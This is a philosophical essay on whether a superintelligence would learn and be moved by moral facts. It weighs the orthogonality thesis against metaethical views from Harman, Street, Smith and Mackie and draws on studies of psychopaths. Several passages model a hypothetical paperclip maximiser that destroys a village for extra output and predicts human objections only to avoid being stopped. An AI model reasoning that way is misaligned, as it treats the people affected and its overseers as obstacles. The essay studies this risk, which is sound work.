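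But a machine that loses a worthless goal does not necessarily gain a good one. De Blanc's method compares models only by what they predict, so nothing in it would steer a paperclip goal towards moral value. Good goals can be lost in the same way. A machine that protects people has to recognise them, and if its new model describes only quantum fields, it has to work out which patterns in those fields are people. If it gets this wrong, it could stop protecting some people while still predicting exactly what will happen to them.

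## Whether a highly intelligent system would learn the moral facts

The machine in the village example knew the correct moral values and gave them no weight. The argument that intelligence guarantees goodness first assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn such values. This is easy to believe for anyone who thinks that people know some moral truths, because it would be odd if a machine that outdid people at everything else didn't know that cruelty is wrong, as most ten-year-olds do.

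### The case for the premise

People often go wrong in ethics because they misjudge consequences, overlook a contradiction or bend the rules in their own favour. A superintelligence should make fewer of these mistakes. In *Ethics and observation*, Harman gives an example of how people catch them. He tests the principle that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. If a doctor can save either the sickest of six dying patients or the other five, the principle implies that the doctor should save the five, which seems right. But it also implies that a doctor should cut up a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which seems clearly wrong. A machine could test far more principles against far more cases than any philosopher could.

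But a test like this needs a verdict on each case. Harman points out that the organ example compares the principle with our feelings about an imagined case, not with the world. A machine could collect people's verdicts and work out which principles fit them best. It would then know a lot about what people think, but it would know about right and wrong only if people's verdicts are a good guide.

### Whether wrongness explains anything we observe

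Harman accepts that if you turned a corner and saw children setting fire to a cat, you could see that this was wrong without working it out. He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton that caused the trail, while the best explanation of yours includes the children, the cat, the petrol and the moral outlook you grew up with. Moral principles may explain why the act is wrong, but they don't seem to explain why you think it is.

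We can put this in terms of probability. Let W be the hypothesis that cruelty to animals is wrong, and let J be the event that you judge the children's act to be wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W given J) = P(W) × P(J given W) / P(J).

If Harman is right, someone who knows your upbringing will give J the same probability, perhaps 95%, whether or not W is true. P(J given W) then equals P(J), so learning J leaves the probability of W unchanged. The physicist's thought, by contrast, is evidence of a proton. Suppose the physicist has the thought 90% of the time when there is a proton and 10% of the time when there isn't. If the chance of a proton was 50% beforehand, the thought raises it to 90%. A machine that changed its beliefs only in response to evidence like this would learn about protons, but your reaction to the cat would not make it any more confident that cruelty is wrong.

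The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replies by asking what you would have thought if the act had not been wrong. Harman's argument suggests that you would still have judged it wrong. Sturgeon disagrees, because two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. For the act not to be wrong, the children would have to be doing something else, such as burning leaves, and then you would not have judged it wrong.

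Sturgeon also thinks that moral facts help to explain historical events. Course notes from Pomona College (2022) discuss one of his examples, Woodworth, an officer who failed to rescue a party of stranded travellers because he was "no damned good". According to Sturgeon, being no good is the same thing as having certain personality traits, but people had to discover this and could be mistaken about it.

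This reply may work for people whose moral views are already roughly correct. It assumes that burning a cat is wrong and burning leaves is not, and then shows that your judgement follows the difference. A machine with no moral views can't start from that assumption. It would expect you to object to burning cats but not leaves under either a theory on which cruelty is wrong or one on which cruelty is fine. Sturgeon could answer that physicists rely on background theories too, but a false theory of protons will eventually make false predictions, while a false moral theory may never do so. The course notes add that Sturgeon still has to explain how people discover which traits make someone bad, and that this is not easy.

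Harman describes another way in which observations could count as moral evidence. Facts about the average American never explain our observations of particular Americans, but we can learn about the average by studying particular people, because it depends on them. If wrongness depended as directly on suffering, a machine could find out which acts are wrong by measuring suffering. It would still have to choose the right calculation, and it might never do so, just as a tax office could know every income in a country without working out the average.

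### Facts that cause nothing

Many realists think that moral facts, like numbers, have no effects on anything. In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers if they have no effects. He thought that knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, as when light from a tree reaches someone's eye. As Clarke-Doane (2016) explains in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, hardly any philosophers now accept this requirement, partly because it seems to rule out knowledge of general truths. For example, we know that all copper conducts electricity, although most copper has never had any effect on us.

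Hartry Field restated the problem without the causal requirement. He granted that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we have some reason to hold them. But if our beliefs match the facts so well, it should be possible to explain why. If an explanation seems impossible even in principle, we have a reason to doubt the beliefs. Eyesight passes this test, because biologists can explain how eyes work and why animals with accurate vision evolved. Michael Huemer describes the same challenge for moral realists, who have to explain how it could be "anything more than chance" that someone's moral beliefs are true if that person never interacts with moral properties.

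A realist can reply that our moral beliefs are safe, meaning that we could not easily have formed false ones by the same method. A true belief is unsafe if the facts could easily have been different while we went on believing the same thing. This can't happen with basic moral principles if they are necessary. A true belief is also unsafe if we could easily have believed something else while the facts stayed the same. This would not happen if evolution was always going to give creatures like us the belief that pain is bad. Clarke-Doane makes a similar case for the safety of basic mathematical beliefs, though he admits that it relies on speculation about evolution.

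This reply is harder to make for a machine. Suppose engineers train one on a million descriptions of events, each labeled "good" or "bad", and it comes to believe that suffering is bad. If the engineers could easily have swapped the labels, the machine could easily have believed the opposite, so its belief is not safe even if it is true. If the engineers would never have swapped the labels, because their own moral beliefs are too firm, the machine's belief may be safe. But the machine then owes its moral knowledge to the engineers rather than to its intelligence, since a more intelligent machine would have learned the swapped labels just as well.

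### Beliefs that evolution shaped

Sharon Street's challenge in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) concerns where our moral beliefs came from. She lists some judgements that people make in many different times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should treat people well if they have treated us well. She then asks why we don't make the opposite judgements. A creature that saw an act's danger as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Natural selection has therefore had a huge influence on what people value, mostly by shaping simpler tendencies that we share with other animals. If we had evolved to be more like lions, she suggests, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children.

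A realist has to say how evolution's influence on our moral judgements is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth, but only by luck. She thinks careful reflection can't solve the problem, because we can only test our moral judgements against other moral judgements, and evolution has influenced those too.

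The realist may instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested something similar when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the giraffe's long neck. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to protect their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The feeling worked much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and we can explain why people have the feeling without mentioning moral truths.

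In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) offers a reply, which he calls a pre-established harmony, for realists who think that moral facts neither cause our beliefs nor depend on them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains that this kind of account links two sets of facts through a third factor, which here is survival. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favours creatures that survive, so it has given us beliefs that favour survival and whatever promotes it. Many of those beliefs will then be true, although moral facts had no part in producing them.

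Critics object that Enoch's explanation still depends on luck. He no longer needs a separate coincidence to explain why each of our many moral beliefs is true, but he still needs one, that evolution happened to favour something good. He also has to assume a moral truth, that survival is good, to explain how we came to know moral truths. He could fairly answer that biologists also rely on their eyes when they explain why eyesight is reliable.

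Even if Enoch is right about people, his explanation works only for minds that came from a process favouring something good. Suppose engineers build thousands of machines, keep the ones that make the most paperclips, and repeat this with modified copies. They may end up with machines that rank outcomes by the number of paperclips. Under Enoch's explanation, this ranking would be roughly correct only if paperclips were good. And if Street is right about reflection, more intelligence would help the machines make their rankings consistent but would not bring them closer to the moral truth.

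### A missing faculty

Some realists believe that people grasp basic moral truths directly, through a kind of rational insight. A machine with the same insight could presumably find the same truths, but a machine might lack that insight. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a system could plan superbly and still lack some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully.

He does not say what this faculty might be. It might be the ability to feel pain, if nobody can fully understand why pain is bad without having felt it. Someone who has never seen colours can still measure the light that objects reflect and predict which ones other people will call red. Her predictions may even be better than theirs. In the same way, a machine might be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and predict which acts people will call cruel, without understanding what is bad about cruelty.

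A critic can answer that this saves the orthogonality thesis only by narrowing it. People will try to stop a machine that wants to turn the world into paperclips, so it has to predict their actions, which often depend on their moral views. Without the faculty, it would predict them badly and so be bad at pursuing exactly those goals that threaten people. A machine that had the faculty would understand the moral facts, and if understanding them is enough to motivate anyone, it would leave people alone. The machine could then be superintelligent only about goals that don't require it to predict people, such as calculating digits of pi unnoticed.

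The criticism assumes that predicting people requires understanding moral facts, when it may only require knowing what people believe. Harman considers whether children might set fire to a cat precisely because it is wrong. He concludes that their belief that it is wrong explains what they do, and that whether the belief is true seems irrelevant to the explanation.

People's reactions to something completely new are harder to predict. Perhaps the machine could predict them only by simulating people's moral thinking in detail. But it could use the simulation for prediction and still choose its own plans by how many paperclips they would produce, just as a novelist can work out what a devout character would do without becoming devout.

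The critic is right that some goals would be out of reach. A machine that can't comprehend what is right could not reliably do what is right, however well it planned. This narrows the orthogonality thesis, but the goal it excludes is a moral one.

### What the answer is worth to a paperclip maximiser

Even a machine able to learn the moral facts may have no reason to try. Bostrom points out that an agent need not value knowledge for its own sake, and that gaining and storing it takes time and effort. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

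Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information to an agent as

(the expected score of its best choice with the information) − (the expected score of its best choice without it).

Information that would not change any decision has zero value. In the village example, plan A makes 100 paperclips and plan B makes 90. Suppose a machine with λ at 0 does not know whether destroying the village has a moral value of −1000 or 0. It picks plan A and expects 100 paperclips, and it would do the same if it learned either answer. The information is therefore worth 100 − 100 = 0. If moral inquiry used up resources that could have made even one paperclip, the machine would do better not to inquire.

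A machine that gives some weight to morality has more reason to learn the moral facts. Suppose that weight, λ, is 0.015 and the moral value of destroying the village is equally likely to be −500 or −1000. Plan A then scores either 92.5 or 85, for an average of 88.75, so if the machine doesn't know the moral value, it picks plan B and scores 90. If it does know, it picks plan A when the value is −500 and scores 92.5, and picks plan B when the value is −1000 and scores 90. Its average is then 91.25, so knowing the moral value is worth 1.25.

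Now suppose that the machine with λ at 0 doesn't know whether the people nearby think plan A is wrong. If they do, a 20% chance that they will stop it cuts plan A's expected yield to 80 paperclips, as before, and plan B is better, with 90. If they don't, plan A makes 100. If the machine thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, it expects 90 paperclips from either plan. If it finds out first, it can pick plan B when people object and plan A when they don't, for an average of 95. Finding out adds five paperclips on average, so the machine has a reason to do it if the search would reduce its output by less than that.

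False moral beliefs affect the machine's choice as much as true ones. Suppose people wrongly believed that plan B was wicked because it meant digging into a sacred hill, and there was a 20% chance they would stop it. Plan B's expected yield would fall to 72. To choose well, the machine needs a good theory of what people believe about right and wrong and how they act on those beliefs. It can have this theory without any view on whether the beliefs are true, just as a lawyer can predict a judge's ruling without deciding whether it would be just.

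The theory could be very sophisticated. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how we would evaluate possible outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with more memory and intelligence. A paperclip maximiser might be able to answer this accurately. The question is about what people would think, so the maximiser doesn't have to decide whether they would be right.

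Bostrom notes that the usual way of calculating the value of information makes some unrealistic assumptions. One is that knowledge has no value for its own sake, so the calculation would not fit a machine that was curious about ethics. Another is that other agents can't see into the machine's mind. If people could inspect its moral beliefs and would trade only with machines whose beliefs they liked, it would have a reason to acquire those beliefs, whether or not they were true.

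A machine might also come across moral truths without looking for them. If it learned from everything people have written, it would encounter the correct moral theory, provided somebody had written it down. It would also encounter many incorrect theories, and making paperclips would give it no reason to work out which was correct. Many intelligent machines may well learn the moral facts, especially if people train them to reason about ethics. But the premise is that every sufficiently intelligent system would learn them, and a paperclip maximiser could make just as many paperclips without ever working out which theory is correct.

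## Whether knowing a moral fact motivates

A machine that has read everything people have written may well form true beliefs about right and wrong. The argument that intelligence guarantees goodness also requires that these beliefs would motivate the machine and that this motivation would prevail over its other goals. In 1998, Bostrom distinguished recognising what is good from being motivated by it, but philosophers have argued about the connection for much longer.

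Both premises seem plausible from human experience. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong usually feels some pressure to stop, and if she later changes her mind, the pressure usually goes away. Most other beliefs don't create such pressure on their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) points out, believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection does not by itself move anyone to take it. The patient must also want to get better or think she ought to treat the infection.

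### Three claims that seem inconsistent

Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent with one another. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) restates them roughly as follows.

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact, namely what it is right to do.
2. Someone who judges an act right has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
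3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are separate states.

If a moral judgement is just a belief, and no belief motivates without a separate desire, then someone could make a moral judgement without having any desire to act on it. The claim that moral judgements motivate seems to rule this out. Smith sorts the standard metaethical theories by which of these three claims they give up, and each has a different consequence for a machine.

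A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements are beliefs. On a view like his, a machine could list every fact about the destruction of a village, including how much the villagers suffered, and still not have judged it wrong, because judging it wrong means having an attitude against it. The machine would not have missed a moral fact, because on this view there are none. A realist can't use this view, because holding it means rejecting the argument's first premise.

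Philippa Foot gave up the claim that moral judgements always motivate. If that claim is false, the machine could correctly believe that destroying the village is wrong without this belief affecting any of its desires.

John McDowell denied that motivation always requires a separate desire. If he was right, a machine that really saw why the village should be spared would have some motivation to spare it. But McDowell and others who hold this view think a moral belief has this effect only when it is part of a fuller understanding of the situation and of how to live. A machine might have the belief without that understanding.

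Smith keeps all three claims. He thinks that when we believe an act is right, we believe that everyone would want us to do it if they were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act violates a requirement of rationality. But the desire is a separate state from the belief, so a machine could have the true belief and lack the desire. Smith's analysis also doesn't show that fully rational agents would share any desires, and if they would not, nothing is right in his sense. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still considers the three claims the central problem of metaethics, but he now thinks that his 1994 route to a theory of value leads to a dead end.

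McDowell's is therefore the only one of these positions on which a true moral belief can be enough to give a machine a motive.

### Beliefs and desires in people and machines

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that beliefs never motivate without a desire. It is probably still the most widely held view. One argument for it is that beliefs and desires respond differently to the facts. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should give up the belief if they find none, but someone who wants milk can go on wanting it. Another argument is that people with the same moral belief often behave differently. Two people may both think they have a duty to help famine victims, but only one feels any inclination to send money.

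Anti-Humeans answer that such people may differ in their other beliefs, or that the second person has competing motives. They also point out that people who resist a temptation usually say they thought it was right to resist, without mentioning a desire. Huemer's *Moral Motivation*, a blog post based on a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, defends the view that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that can motivate independently of desire.

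Russ Shafer-Landau gives the example of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She goes to law school, finds the work boring, and leaves after discovering during a summer job that she loves carpentry. Her false belief about what she wanted seems to explain why she enrolled. A Humean can reply that she wanted something else, such as to please her parents or earn a lawyer's salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Humean explanation of this case as more straightforward, but the wider dispute as unresolved.

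A machine could be Humean even if people are not, because under the choice rule a new belief changes its predictions but not U. An anti-Humean could answer that such a machine would not have real moral beliefs, only beliefs about what people call wrong. Many philosophers say the same about people who call an act wrong but feel no motivation to avoid it.

### The amoralist

An amoralist judges that an act is wrong but does not care. Motivational internalists think this is impossible, because sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think it is possible. This dispute is only about moral judgements, but *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, a survey article, warns that philosophers also use "internalism" for other claims, including the claim that an obligation itself requires motivation, perhaps under ideal conditions.

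In 1989 David Brink defended externalism by arguing that we can easily imagine an amoralist, someone who regards certain demands as truly moral, not just as demands that society calls moral, and is unmoved by them. Brink did not think ordinary people are like this. He thought moral motivation could depend on features of human psychology such as sympathy, which would make it "widespread and predictable, even if it is neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding". If so, a machine built without sympathy, or anything like it, could understand morality as well as anyone and not be motivated by it.

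R. M. Hare gave the best-known internalist reply. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. Hare said that such a person uses the word in an "inverted commas" sense. Internalists can say the same about any supposed amoralist who is otherwise rational and competent with moral words.

This explanation works for the criminal but less well for some other people. Imagine a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she isn't depressed and still thinks she ought to help. It is hard to believe that she now means something different by "ought".

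To allow for such cases, some internalists require only that a judgement be suitably connected to other judgements that do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier ones. The philosopher Jon Tresan has considered a version in which a belief counts as moral if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. If a machine that learned moral language from people counted as part of their community, it could make genuine moral judgements without being motivated by them, because other people's motivation would be enough. Other internalists say the connection holds only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser is not psychologically normal, but it may be practically rational.

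Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation reliably changes when their moral judgements change. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about justice and about those they love. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, answers that a desire to be moral can lead someone to care about these things directly.

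The village example shows how an externalist explanation could work for a machine. With the weight λ at 0.015, learning the correct moral value made the machine spare the village, while with λ at 0 it made no difference. So a standing weight on moral value can make a machine's choices follow its moral beliefs, even though the beliefs alone don't motivate it. Smith might not admire such a machine, but its choice would still protect the villagers.

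In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports that 41.18% of the metaethics specialists who answered the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 16.74% gave some other answer. He also reports that 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The argument that intelligence guarantees goodness needs both realism and a strong form of internalism. If the two results describe the same people, the share who accept or lean towards both realism and internalism could be from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the true share towards the lower end.

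### Psychopaths and people with brain injuries

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for real amoralists, since they often harm people without remorse. To find out whether they understand morality, psychologists have given them a test designed for children. The tester describes something bad that a child does, such as hitting someone or talking in class, and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would then be fine but hitting would not.

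The psychologist James Blair gave the test to patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having a psychopathic disorder. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, this small group tended to say that all of the acts would be unacceptable, no matter who allowed them. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022) calls the study influential. One explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they don't see that a victim's suffering is a reason not to hit someone even if the teacher allows it. Internalists can conclude that psychopaths don't fully understand what "wrong" means and so are not amoralists. But the patients' mistake was to be too strict, and they may have tried to sound strict because they hoped to be released.

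Studies using moral dilemmas have produced conflicting results on whether psychopathy affects people's decisions. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites four studies in which it made no difference and three in which it made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. The paper's own finding, stated in its title, fits externalism because it suggests that people's choices can differ from what they judge right.

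*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. The researchers studied members of the public, some of whom scored high on psychopathy and reported bullying people or using force to get money. They asked separately about causing emotional distress and causing physical harm, and found that psychopathy did affect some of the participants' moral judgements. This fits internalism, since it suggests that people who care less also judge differently.

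*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that comes close to testing the inverted-commas reply. American online workers read a series of dilemmas. The researchers asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's knowledge of what society thinks, its connection with their answers should have been the same in both groups. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both this knowledge and people's own standards.

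Brink's amoralist would answer both questions as most people do and then do the act anyway, so neither effect is what we would expect from an amoralist. A person with unusual personal standards, by contrast, does not think the act is wrong.

Adina Roskies found a better candidate in patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they make the same moral judgments as other people. But they often fail to act on those judgments, and emotionally charged material does not produce the usual change in how well their skin conducts electricity. Roskies took this as evidence that they had no motivation, and concluded that internalism is either false or so weak that it is trivial.

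Critics reply that the patients lack moral concepts, use moral words only to report what others call right or wrong, or are motivated after all. Patients injured early in life can be violent, while those injured as adults usually are not. Perhaps moral judgements still motivate the patients injured as adults to some degree, or perhaps these patients act from habit. Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

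Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence favours internalism. In one study he discusses, people read about a marijuana smoker who says that smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and doesn't disapprove of others who smoke it. Most concluded that he doesn't really think it is wrong. They also read about a smoker who feels guilty and disapproves of other smokers but says there is nothing wrong with it. Most thought she does believe it is wrong. The study shows what people are willing to call a moral belief, but not whether someone could hold all the relevant information and remain indifferent.

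Both sides can claim these studies as support because they disagree about what the results would have to show. When a person gives the right answers and doesn't care, an externalist counts the answers as moral judgements without motivation, while an internalist concludes that they were not moral judgements. More data on what patients say and how their skin responds may not settle this. On either view, some people know what others consider wrong and do it anyway.

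Peter Railton draws a different lesson from psychopaths, who also have problems with other kinds of thinking. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a machine without damaging its general intelligence. This would make an amoral superintelligence less likely, but Railton does not claim it would be impossible. Dung replies that a machine could be excellent at moral reasoning and still have no goal that depends on the conclusions.

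### What internalism does not guarantee

Dung also argues that internalism would not make a superintelligence good even if its strongest form were true. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. He then considers a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good ethical advice but has no interest in behaving well. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that the professor makes genuine moral judgements.

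Dung understands internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that learning about morality will change what someone wants. Similarly, nobody who regularly eats meat counts as a vegetarian, but a butcher could learn everything about vegetarianism and keep selling meat. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

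His argument works very well against versions of internalism that treat motivation as a condition for applying a label. Other internalists think that moral beliefs motivate because of what they are about, or because they are a special kind of state that can motivate. On their view, a butcher who acquired such a belief would want to close the shop, and a machine with a genuine moral belief would have a new motive. But someone who relies on this view has to show that every superintelligence would have such beliefs, and could not manage with beliefs that are just as useful for prediction but don't motivate.

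### Facts with motivation built in

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie described an even closer connection between moral truth and motivation. He thought that objective values would have to be like Plato's Good. Anyone who knew such a value would pursue it, whatever they had wanted before, because it would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Mackie believed that when people use ordinary moral language, they claim that such values exist. But he thought these values would be queer entities, unlike anything else in the world, so he concluded that they don't exist and that moral claims are all false.

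Under the choice rule, a value of the kind Mackie described would be a fact that changed U in any machine that learned it, however its engineers had built it. Such values would be very strange, because no fact of chemistry or arithmetic has this effect.

The Friendly AI writers' two claims would conflict if Mackie was right about what objective values would have to be, just as they do if "right" means whatever must motivate anyone who understands it. But a realist doesn't have to accept Mackie's description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers since Mackie have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping what morality requires would produce overriding motivation, and most also reject the idea that moral properties themselves have the power to motivate. Christine Korsgaard comes closer to Mackie's picture when she says that some things in the world, namely people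 and other animals, can tell us what to do and make us do it. A cry for help moves most of us, but a paperclip maximiser might register it only as a sound.

Smith notes that Mackie's later remarks suggest a different objection, to the idea that morality gives people reasons regardless of what they want. Smith distinguishes reasons that justify an action from the psychological states that cause it. Someone with a rotten tooth may have an excellent reason to see a dentist and never go. A realist can therefore say that the machine has a reason to spare the village even if nothing in the machine moves it to do so. Whether ignoring that reason would make the machine irrational is a separate question.

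The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* considers what would follow if moral facts did motivate by themselves. The earlier objection that a machine able to predict people would have to learn these facts, and would then leave people alone, comes from this post.

The author acknowledges some gaps. The machine might acquire only implicit knowledge of moral truths, which might not motivate it. It might also be so powerful that nothing people did could affect its plans, and then it would not need to predict what people would do. The author thinks this is not yet the case, but worries that it could be if people handed control of society to less intelligent systems before building a superintelligence.

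The professor in Dung's example is another difficulty for the post. He knows what people think is right, and why, but doesn't care, so it is possible to predict people without having any motive to spare them.

### Bostrom's three fallbacks

Bostrom notes that the Humean theory would support his orthogonality thesis, since no belief could then force a particular goal on a machine. But he doesn't want to rely on it, so he offers three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate. The philosopher John Danaher assessed them in two blog posts, beginning with *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012).

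Danaher first sets out the objection that Bostrom has to answer. According to this objection, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and accurate moral beliefs motivate agents to act on them. More intelligent agents are therefore more likely to act as morality requires and less likely to have goals that it forbids. Danaher thinks the step about motivation is the obvious weak point, because Humeans reject it.

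A fallback argument is that an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Danaher doubts this because he would expect moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, to motivate very strongly, since a moral belief gives someone a decisive reason to act. But Smith's distinction applies here too. A reason can be decisive about what someone ought to do and still have little effect on what they do. For example, many people keep smoking even though they think they have a decisive reason to stop.

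Bostrom next suggests that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. In 2012 Danaher found this puzzling, since skill at reaching goals seems to require accurate beliefs. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), where he compared Bostrom's suggestion with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and not true belief as such. Danaher suspects that human designers would try to make their machines seek the truth. But he points out that Bostrom only needs to claim that great intelligence does not require true beliefs on every subject, and he finds this claim harder to refute.

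Bostrom's last fallback is that a machine might have nothing like beliefs or desires, in which case the objection about motivating beliefs would not apply. He adds that this works if engineers could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. In 2012 Danaher complained that this condition comes close to restating the orthogonality thesis, and he seems to be right. Natural selection offers a little independent support, because it produces effective designs, such as eyes and wings, without beliefs or desires. But it is very slow and can't plan ahead, so it does not show that a superintelligence could work this way.

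Danaher ends the 2014 post somewhat sympathetic to the idea that moral beliefs motivate, but unsure whether it is true. Given the stakes, he thinks people should proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were correct.

### How much motivation would be enough

Even if every true moral belief brings some motivation, it might be too weak to decide what an agent does. When Smith first presented his three claims, in Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he described the motivating reason that goes with a moral judgement as "not necessarily overriding". Shankar, in *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge*, likewise distinguishes having a moral motivation from acting on it, and argues that the amoralist might account for failures to act but not for a complete lack of motivation. Internalists generally accept that stronger desires can outweigh moral motivation.

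We can use λ to see how much this matters. Suppose internalism guarantees that a machine with true moral beliefs has λ above 0, but not how far above. In the village example, the machine chooses plan B, which spares the village, only if

λ > (extra paperclips from plan A) / (extra moral harm from plan A) = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01.

If λ is 0.005, plan A scores 95 and plan B scores 90, so the machine destroys the village even though it has some motivation to spare it.

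A weak moral motive can still change what the machine does. If plan A's moral cost were 3,000, it would score only 85, and the machine would choose plan B. The machine would also choose the kinder of any two plans that made the same number of paperclips. But people who worry about paperclip maximisers have much larger numbers in mind. If killing everyone had a moral cost of a trillion and made room for a hundred billion billion extra paperclips, λ would have to be above 100 million to stop the machine from doing so.

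Moral motivation can lose to a competing desire in someone who is perfectly well, even if it fails in people mainly because of depression, exhaustion or weakness of will. A father may think he ought to give most of his savings to famine relief and spend them on his daughter's education instead. Similarly, a superintelligence with none of those problems would not have to be malfunctioning to give paperclips far more weight than people.

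A better reply is that moral motivation might grow with understanding. People who see a famine for themselves often give more than people who read about it, and a superintelligence could understand the villagers' suffering in far greater detail than any visitor. Perhaps its motivation to spare them would be that much stronger. But greater intelligence would also help the machine find ways to make more paperclips, so it would have more to gain by destroying the village. For the machine to act morally every time, its moral motivation would always have to outweigh its desire for those gains, and internalism doesn't imply that it would.

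## Whether a rational agent could keep a worthless goal

People who think intelligence guarantees goodness can also argue that a machine is making a mistake if it fully understands the villagers' suffering and still prefers ten extra paperclips. On this view, being rational partly means having sensible goals. A fully rational mind would see that paperclips are not worth a village and stop wanting them, just as it would stop believing something it saw to be false.

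This notion of rationality is "thick" because it covers ends as well as means, unlike the "thin" notion of instrumental rationality, which covers only means.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

The best-known example of an irrational end comes from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will come on a Tuesday. Once Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose a very painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

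Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If he is right, someone can have an irrational preference without getting any facts wrong. Wanting to fill the universe with paperclips seems at least as arbitrary.

Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but replies that the man could still be very intelligent, because someone like that could excel at predicting and planning. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this narrow sense because he wants to work out what different systems would do. A system that fell short of a philosopher's standards of rationality could still be powerful enough to change the world.

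Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects that such a person would also be bad at planning. He borrows a character from Street called Hortense, who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. Bostrom holds that almost any agent has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Hortense's goals change twice a week, so Petersen concludes that she is irrational even by Bostrom's standard.

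Petersen may be right about Hortense, but a paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so it doesn't have to plan against its future self. Street defended indifference to future Tuesdays, and she also described someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. Petersen agrees that this person's indifference would be coherent. Anyone who calls the paperclip maximiser irrational therefore has to rely on Parfit's complaint that such preferences are arbitrary.

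### The argument from full rationality

The blog post that ended up close to 50% on the orthogonality thesis relies on this complaint. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some things, such as happiness, are objectively worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. A fully rational agent would recognise this and pursue what is worth pursuing, just as it would care about pain on Tuesdays.
3. A machine intelligent enough to take over the world would be fully rational, and not only good at choosing means.

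Therefore such a machine would not turn the world into paperclips.

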